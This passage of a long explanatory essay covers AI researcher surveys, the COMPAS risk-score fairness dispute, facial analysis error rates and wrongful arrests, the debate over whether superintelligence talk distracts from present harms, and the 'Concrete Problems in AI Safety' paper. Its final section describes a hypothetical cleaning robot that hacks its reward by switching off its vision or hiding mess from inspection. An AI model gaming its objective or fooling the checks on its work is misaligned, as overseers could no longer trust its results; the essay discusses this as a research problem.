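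Both conclusions go further than the answers allow. The question asked for only one worry, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still have named fake news, which is happening already. The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" covers what Bostrom was writing about, and including it and "human disempowerment" would raise the share to as much as 8.4%. That is still small, but no single category reached 11%. When the team asked whether artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed, which would be surprising if researchers saw AI as just another technology.

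Their result corrects a false impression that the AI Impacts figures can give, that AI researchers think mainly about extinction. The December 2024 survey supports them. In it, AI Impacts also asked how concerned people were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, large-scale manipulation of public opinion for 77%, and a powerful AI with badly chosen goals for 46%. When asked about concern, researchers in both surveys put misinformation well ahead of rogue machines. The surveys seem to contradict each other mainly because people compare answers about probability in one with answers about priorities in the other.

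AI Impacts' analysis included about 8% of the people it invited, and the London team's included about 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be typical. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews returned to Etzioni's question in a much smaller poll. It asked 103 researchers when they expected a superintelligence, defined as a system far better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 12.7% said it might take more than 25 years and 5.9% thought it existed already. In 2016, 67.5% of the AAAI fellows Etzioni surveyed had said more than 25 years. An online poll of 103 people is weak evidence, and its respondents were not AAAI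 fellows, so probably only part of the difference reflects a change of opinion.

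## Harms already present: the COMPAS risk scores and facial analysis

Bias was seldom the main worry of researchers in the London survey, but it was one of the few harms that anyone had measured. During the 2010s, journalists and researchers obtained the outputs of software already in use, checked them against what had happened, and published separate error rates for different groups. The two best-known examples are COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending, and commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph.

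### What COMPAS did in court

Northpointe, now called equivant, made COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and sold it to courts, prisons and probation departments. Its 137-item questionnaire was filled in from criminal records and an interview. No item asked about race, but some asked whether a parent had ever gone to jail or how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

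COMPAS scores ran from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a score compares a defendant with a group of similar people and does not give the defendant's own chance of reoffending. Northpointe kept secret how it calculated the scores.

The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS scores in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, because its jails were crowded and it did not want to build another. In Wisconsin, judges also saw the scores at sentencing. *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes the Wisconsin case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county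 jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. After one of Northpointe's founders testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, the judge cut the term to eighteen months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

### ProPublica's error rates

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested whether COMPAS made different mistakes about Black and white defendants. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

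ProPublica's reporters counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period used in Northpointe's own guide. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count, but minor offences such as driving with an expired licence did. They treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

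| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of those *not* arrested again who had a higher-risk label | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of those arrested again who had a low-risk label | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk labels that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled lower risk. ProPublica illustrated this with Brisha Borden, a Black eighteen-year-old who took a child's bicycle and scored 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery who stole tools and scored 3. Borden was not charged with any new crimes in the next two years, while Prater went to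 prison for a warehouse burglary. Reporters can find a striking pair like this in almost any large set of records, so the error rates are much better evidence.

The gap remained when ProPublica raised the threshold and counted only high scores as "higher risk". Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled higher risk.

### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (equivant) "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that the scores were biased. It argued that the right test was whether a label meant the same thing for Black and white defendants, and the last row of the table shows that it roughly did. About six in ten people with a higher-risk label reoffended in each group. Other researchers checked the individual scores and found that each one also corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

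This property matters to a judge. If 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended but only 40% of Black defendants with that score did, a judge who treated the two groups alike would be too harsh on the Black defendants.

Northpointe also criticised ProPublica for using different groups of people in different tests. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says that one method needed two full years of records for each person and the other did not. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the two-year data. ProPublica had dropped people without two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had, so the data contained too many reoffenders. This made the reoffending rates in the first row of the table and the share of correct labels in the last row too high. It had little effect on the two error rates, because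 one is calculated only among reoffenders and the other only among everyone else, so ProPublica's main finding still held after the correction.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' numbers had to conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV, the "positive predictive value", be the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and let FNR be the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is then

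$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

This follows from how the four quantities are defined, so it holds for any tool. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of a tool's labels are correct and it misses 35% of reoffenders.

In a group of 1,000 people where half reoffend, the tool labels 325 of the 500 reoffenders high risk. If they make up 60% of everyone it labels high risk, it also labels about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%.

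In a group of 1,000 where 30% reoffend, the tool labels as high risk 195 of the 300 people who reoffend and 130 of the 700 who do not. Its false positive rate is therefore only 19%.

Suppose a risk tool's high-risk labels are equally reliable in two groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. If the first group has a higher reoffending rate, its members who don't reoffend can still be more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk as those in the second. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so an imperfect tool whose labels were equally reliable for both races could not also have had equal false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, could not have fixed this by removing a biased question.

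The identity does not determine how large the gap has to be, or which error rate has to differ. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the labels equally reliable, would make the tool miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% before. She thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal reliability, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

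Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues reached a parallel result at about the same time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that state a probability, and set three conditions:

- Among people given a probability of, say, 40%, about 40% of each group should reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
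- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. A method that nearly meets all three must also come close to one of those exceptions. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer faces the same conflict.

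### Choosing between the measures

Neither proof shows which measure should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Different measures matter to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about false positives. A judge needs to know what a score means, and a future victim would want the tool to miss as few reoffenders as possible.

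Equalizing error rates also has drawbacks. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) looked for the rule that would best protect the public under several proposed definitions of fairness. For those definitions, the best rule set a different risk threshold for detaining people of each race. Two defendants with the same estimated risk could then be treated differently because one was Black. In the Broward data, meeting these definitions could substantially reduce public safety. But keeping a single threshold means that more Black defendants who would not have reoffended go to jail.

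The effect of the gap also depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a higher-risk label adds twelve months to every sentence, then by Chouldechova's formula, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve an average of 12 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants. If the label instead leads to drug treatment or help finding work, the same gap could benefit Black defendants. A county can therefore reduce the harm by changing how it uses the scores, even if it cannot make every error rate equal.

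ProPublica's figures show that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled higher risk, but not that Northpointe's formula treated a Black defendant worse than a white one with the same record. Differences in reoffending rates would produce a gap even if it treated them the same. Chouldechova found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. That result depends on how well the adjustment captures the effects of age and criminal history.

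### Arrests are not crimes

Both sides measured reoffending by arrests, but police leave most crimes unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed another crime without getting caught.

This would matter less if police caught everyone at the same rate. Suppose half the defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The recorded rates would be 40% and 30%, so an accurate predictor of arrests would give higher scores in the first neighbourhood, although defendants there are no more likely to reoffend. The scores would pass Northpointe's test, but a score that means a 40% chance of arrest would correspond to a 50% chance of reoffending in the first neighbourhood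 and 67% in the second.

There is evidence that this happens with drug crime. Dnews' *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;* ("Can algorithms judge?") describes a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who gave data on drug arrests in Oakland, California, to a program that predicts where crime will occur. The program would have sent officers mainly to Black and low-income neighbourhoods, although surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. More patrols would lead to more arrests there, which would make the next prediction look correct. The size of the problem probably varies by crime, since police are much more likely to learn of a murder than of drug use, wherever it happens. Nobody knows how much it affected the Broward figures.

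### Gender Shades

Facial analysis caused a public scandal before researchers had good measurements of its errors. In June 2015 a Black software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label from the app. The incident was humiliating and easy to understand, but it did not show how often such mistakes happened.

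Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research measured a related problem in "Gender Shades" (2018). They suspected that the usual collections of test photographs hid errors, because about 80% of the faces in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. They built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by sex and by a six-point scale of skin type that dermatologists use. They then ran commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its program as Face++. Each program had to say whether a face was male or female. The error rates were:

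| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program had an overall error rate of 6.3%, so a customer who looked only at the average would not have known that it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. The portraits were well lit and taken from the front, which should have made the task easy.

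IBM and Microsoft promised improvements, and all three companies released new versions within months. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate in guessing the sex of darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon, which had not been in the first test, had an error rate of 31.4% for the same group. It objected that police used its software to match faces to names, which is a different task from guessing a person's sex. The objection was correct, but Amazon had not shown that its matching worked equally well for everyone.

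The companies could close most of the gap because a photograph usually contains enough information for a program to give the answer the test counts as correct. Facial analysis is therefore close to the exception for perfect prediction in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues. Better training pictures can reduce errors for every group at once, whereas nobody can predict from a questionnaire exactly who will commit a crime.

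### Comparison with the case about superintelligence

ProPublica published its data, so Northpointe could check its claims, Chouldechova could explain them and Barenstein could find a mistake in them three years later. Buolamwini and Raji could repeat the first facial analysis test and see whether the programs had improved. Bostrom's argument was about a machine that did not exist, so nobody could count its failures. People could still look for a weak premise, and the surveys could report what researchers believed. Because the findings on COMPAS and facial analysis could be checked, they were useful to people such as Kate Crawford, who wanted attention on present harms.

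The harm could also be traced to particular products and companies, although less directly than the headlines suggested. ProPublica counted 1,282 people in Broward County who were labeled higher risk and did not reoffend, but it did not know how many of them went to jail because of the label. A Broward judge told its reporters that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. People with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but this could also have been because they were poorer and could not afford bail. Zilly's case is stronger evidence because the judge said what difference the score had made.

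None of this counts against Bostrom's argument, because there would have been no catastrophe to measure in 2016 whether he was right or wrong. Better evidence for a harm justifies more confidence that it is real, but it does not show how bad a different, unmeasured harm might be.

People harmed by existing systems could also go to court, unlike the future victims in Bostrom's argument. Eric Loomis did so in Wisconsin after a judge cited his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score judged him as a member of a group, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

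The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, and held that judges may consider the scores within certain limits. The score had not determined his sentence, since the sentencing judge had given other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence anyway. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the court also noted that ProPublica's study and others raised concerns about race, and that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. It required that judges receive written warnings about such problems. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Loomis could challenge the score, but he never learned how Northpointe calculated it.

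### Wrongful arrests and facial recognition

Courts have since faced a more direct harm, in which police arrest the wrong person after a program matches a face to a photograph. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen such arrests in the United States in recent years. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* describes three in Detroit, all of Black people. One was Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for eleven hours in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. The article adds that the most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that most programs still misidentify women, older people and people with darker skin more often.

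A more accurate program would not have prevented all of these cases. In 2019, Detroit's policy already barred officers from arresting someone on the basis of a match alone. In Minnesota, Kylese Perryman spent five days in jail, accused of a carjacking and robbery. His lawyers said that a home camera had filmed him at a party at the time, and that he had tattoos while the suspect had none. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports that the city of Bloomington settled his lawsuit and agreed to change its procedures. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, is suing over six months in jail for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

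In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such suits. No court has yet decided whether the detective is liable. The ruling resembles the one in Loomis's case, since both let officials use a program's output along with other evidence. But the threat of damages gives police a stronger reason to check a match than a warning would, since a warning is easy to ignore.

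Lawsuits have changed how Detroit police use facial recognition. After a 2024 settlement brought in stricter rules, the number of searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025. All nine were for Black men, and only one produced a lead.

### Later studies and laws

Research after 2016 made COMPAS look less impressive but did not suggest that it was unusually biased. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that untrained online volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which was right in roughly 65% of cases. equivant replied that they had misdescribed its model and had not tested their own model on an independent sample. Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment compulsory in 2011. According to Dnews's summary of her results, judges released more people for a while and then returned to their old habits, and white defendants gained most from the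 change. Her study measured what judges did, which cannot be inferred from ProPublica's error rates.

Lawmakers have disagreed about how to respond. In 2018 Congress made risk assessment a standard part of the federal prison system. Two years later, California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. In 2020 Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police without a national law, and IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. A tool that also relies on a person's criminal record may fall outside that ban.

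New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since 2023. Auditors compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race. This is another measure of fairness. It ignores whether the selections were correct, and Chouldechova thought it suited hiring better than criminal justice. But applicants may find it hard to prove that a program rejected them. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent discrimination cases as showing that an employer can win without the court deciding whether it used AI.

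## Did talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is the claim that concern about future superintelligence draws attention and money away from present harms. In June 2016, a month after ProPublica published its COMPAS figures, Kate Crawford argued in *The New York Times* that AI had a "white guy problem", and that hand-wringing over superintelligence was a symptom of it. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quotes her as saying that an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might be the biggest risk for the affluent white men who dominated the debate, but that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". The philosopher Luciano Floridi called the idea of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting".

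### Crawford and Calo's "blind spot"

In October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a fuller case in *Nature* (Crawford and Calo 2016). They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought the real problem with computers was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". They wrote that hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI, yet researchers had no agreed way to assess its lasting effects on people.

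Crawford and Calo criticized the usual ways of dealing with such effects. Companies mostly fixed problems after public criticism, as Google did when its software labelled Black people as gorillas. Some designers asked future users about their values, but they usually assumed the product would be built and rarely asked whether a hospital or court should have it at all. Public debate concentrated on thought experiments. Bostrom's superintelligence was the most popular, followed by the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo thought the car puzzle left out larger questions, such as whether the money would be better spent on public transport.

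Crawford and Calo called these approaches valuable but insufficient, and proposed adding a "social-systems analysis". Researchers would consider a system's possible effects on everyone at every stage, from the first idea to regulation, drawing on law, sociology, anthropology and other fields. For example, police in Chicago used a program to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the program made those people more likely to become police targets but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted analysts to examine the history behind the police data, consult residents, and ask whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

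Their other main example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, although their risk was high. The hospital automatically sent these patients to intensive care, so its records showed few of them needing further care. A doctor who followed the program would have sent them home. The researchers noticed the pattern and never used the program on patients, so technical checks can catch such errors too. But explaining this error required knowing the hospital's routine.

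The line introducing the article in *Nature* said that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from real risks. The article itself offers no evidence that anyone had moved from studying present harms to studying future ones. It shows that present harms existed and argues that funders should spend much more on studying them. That argument could be right even if Bostrom had never written his book.

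### The White House workshops

Crawford and Calo had both helped to organise a series of five White House workshops on AI, held between May and July that year. The series covered the concerns of both communities. One workshop in Pittsburgh was about safety and control, and the AI Now symposium in New York was about social and economic effects. According to Crawford's list of publications, the symposium's report went to the White House science office.

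That office also received 161 written responses, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of several. Bostrom's institute recommended research on how to interrupt an AI system and how a machine could learn what people want. The AAAI replied that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding, so at least one business lobby was not using those fears to divert attention from its members' products.

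On 12 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety risks and investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

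The report also treated fairness and safety as related technical problems, since engineers try to prevent unintended results in both cases. In one of its examples, a program that looks for false names on a website might learn that unique first names are suspicious. It might then wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group because few other users share their names, even if its designers were not prejudiced.

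MIRI called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the long-term risk and recommended research. Barack Obama was less worried. He had told his national security team to concentrate on nearer dangers, and expected later generations to see general AI coming and work out what to do.

In Washington in 2016, then, talk of superintelligence did not displace discussion of present harms. There is less support for the claim that the same policies suit both. Andrew Critch of MIRI argued in a submission to the White House that researchers needed a theory of superintelligent machines before testing any, rather than building something and seeing what happens. Correcting a biased risk score would not produce that theory.

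### Is there one pot of money?

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Attention and money are limited, and work on long-term and present problems draws on the same supply.
2. Concern about superintelligence takes some of that supply away from work on present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more.

Conclusion: people should give superintelligence less attention and money, and present harms more.

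Work on superintelligence and work on present harms may not compete for the same limited attention and money. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 because he feared superintelligence, and nothing suggests that he would otherwise have spent it on studying risk scores. Scientists and government committees can more easily divide their time between the two kinds of work.

The writer Robert Hart made the opposite claim in Undark in May 2017. He called distraction a legitimate concern but said its proponents had offered no evidence beyond intuition. He thought Bostrom and others had more likely brought attention and money to AI's present problems. His example was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which began with $13 million. According to Hart, its sister organisation, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had done much of the work of securing this money.

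One centre is weak evidence. The Leverhulme Centre also studied long-term questions, so only part of the $13 million supported the work that Crawford wanted. Hart also did not show that the money would have gone elsewhere if nobody had worried about superintelligence. Still, the case counts against the assumption that every dollar raised by one community is lost to the other.

Other grants suggest that work on present harms was not short of donors at the time. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and others started a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, nearly three times Musk's gift. In November 2023 ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million towards reducing AI's harms and using it in the public interest. For long-term work, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025)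 puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. These figures do not show which side received more overall, because they compare one funder's grants over several years with a pledge by ten foundations.

Even complete funding figures could support either side. Suppose that fairness research receives $2 million a year, and alarm about superintelligence then attracts a new donor who gives $10 million to long-term research and $1 million to fairness. Funding for fairness research has risen by 50%, to $3 million, but its share of the total has fallen from 100% to 23%. A critic would emphasise the smaller share, while a defender would emphasise the larger amount. The distraction argument holds only if fairness research receives less money than it would have without the alarm, and nobody can observe that directly.

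### How the argument changed in 2023

The argument persisted after 2016. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one participant said that the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this did not mean it was the greatest risk.

The argument that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms became much more prominent after ChatGPT. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A *Nature* editorial soon replied that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

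In 2016 Crawford and Calo were concerned with what researchers studied and the public discussed. The critics of 2023 worried more that regulators would be distracted, and some questioned the companies' motives. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Gender Shades", described the talk of extinction as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. On this view, an executive who talks about a machine that does not exist can appear responsible without fixing the products his company sells.

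Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues relied less on motives in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a global priority would necessarily take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effects on workers. They also pointed out that rules for extinction and for present harms could conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models to stop a dangerous one from spreading might make companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. But they did not want research on existential risk to stop, and thought that some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, would be useful immediately.

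Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed and tested the newer argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws about future AI.

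They found little support for the four claims. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. In other industries, such as tobacco, executives have dominated policy debates by playing risks down. Google also responded to a present embarrassment in February 2024, when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Later that year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

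Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some distraction was possible, since a developer who cleans biased training data may be doing nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so they had a stake in the debate. They also showed mainly that present harms kept getting attention, but those harms might have received more if fewer people had talked about extinction. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics. It emphasised existential risk, and the time spent on that during the two-day meeting could not be spent on present harms.

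Newsom's veto is now weaker evidence, because in September 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots, so California's lawmakers were able to address both subjects. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the vetoed bill, which also counts against the idea that companies benefit from talk of catastrophe.

### An experiment with headlines

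Effects on public concern are easier to test than effects on funding or lawmaking. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. If talk of catastrophe distracts people, those who read about it should have become less worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

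The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained much greater. Hoes has called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" on social media. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but points out that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

The result is good evidence against the simple argument that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Someone answering a survey can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, whereas a foundation cannot spend the same money on two projects. The participants also read a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and they did not have to write a law or choose a career. Hoes concluded cautiously, in the University of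 Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that messages about human extinction have not led to sustained public action on AI. In their account, people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who want action on present harms have less reason to worry that talk of extinction will distract the public.

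### Which harms deserve more?

One can argue that present harms deserve more resources because people are already suffering from them and researchers can check whether a remedy works. Bostrom replied that an existential catastrophe would be incomparably worse. But where the next dollar should go depends on how much it would achieve as well as on the certainty and size of the harm, and nobody could measure what a dollar would achieve for research on superintelligence.

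Loi and colleagues, who wrote for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, defend this premise but also take long-term risks seriously, and they think the two kinds of work could in principle help each other. They object to longtermist arithmetic like Bostrom's because they think it will always override concern about violations of living people's rights, however much evidence there is of those violations. They also suggest that present abuses could lead to a later catastrophe, because human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat.

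This is a fair criticism of anyone who ranks causes by Bostrom's sum alone, but it does not apply to someone who worries about extinction only for the sake of people now alive. Someone who accepts the sum but thinks surveillance could lead to permanent tyranny would have a longtermist reason to work on surveillance.

Experts do not agree on an order either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% chose the concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%. The leading answers are also hard to classify as present or future risks, since cyberattacks already happen and could become far worse.

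### Whose risks count

Crawford's complaint about the "white guy problem" would apply even if there were enough money to address every risk. She claimed that a narrow group decided which risks mattered, and that its members worried about a future superintelligence partly because they faced few of AI's present dangers.

The National Science and Technology Council reported that women made up 13.7% of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences in 2015, and that Black and Hispanic Americans were severely underrepresented in the field. These findings cover AI researchers in general, including those who built the biased systems, so they do not show that the few who worried about superintelligence were less diverse than their colleagues.

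A person's situation plausibly affects which problems they notice. Buolamwini began investigating facial analysis after a program failed to detect her own face, and a team whose faces it detected could have missed the fault for years. This explains how a field can overlook a harm, but it does not show that Bostrom's argument is wrong. A rich man's fear may still be well founded, and extinction would also kill the people whom present systems harm.

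The complaint also calls for a different remedy. Moving money from MIRI to a university's fairness laboratory would not by itself give a defendant in Broward County any say over how a court scored him. Crawford and Calo's proposal to consult the people a system affects would do more to give him one, and a government could adopt it without deciding how likely superintelligence is.

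## Safety problems in real learning systems: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, the month of Crawford's article on AI's "white guy problem", six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that engineers could study without taking a view on superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about "accidents", which it defines as cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected.

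*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that public discussion had focused on extreme scenarios, citing Bostrom's book, and that this focus could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the problems "minor issues today" that would be important in future systems. The paper expected this because developers were turning to reinforcement learning, placing programs in more complex environments, and letting them act with less supervision.

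### Five ways to clean an office badly

The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that learns to clean an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, because it earns reward for seeing no mess | The objective has a loophole |
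| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone along with the sweet wrappers | People cannot check its work often enough |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out new methods | Learning by trial and error does damage |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having seen a pet before | Conditions differ from those in training |

In the oversight problem, the designer knows what a good result is, but measuring it takes too much time or effort to do often. For a robot cleaning an office, the ideal measure might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. The robot has to learn from signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the robot the user's full judgment only occasionally and letting it learn which of the easier signs predict that judgment.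 The robot would then gain nothing by hiding a mess under the rug, because a clean-looking floor would stop predicting a good inspection. The simulated backflip experiment a year later used a similar idea.

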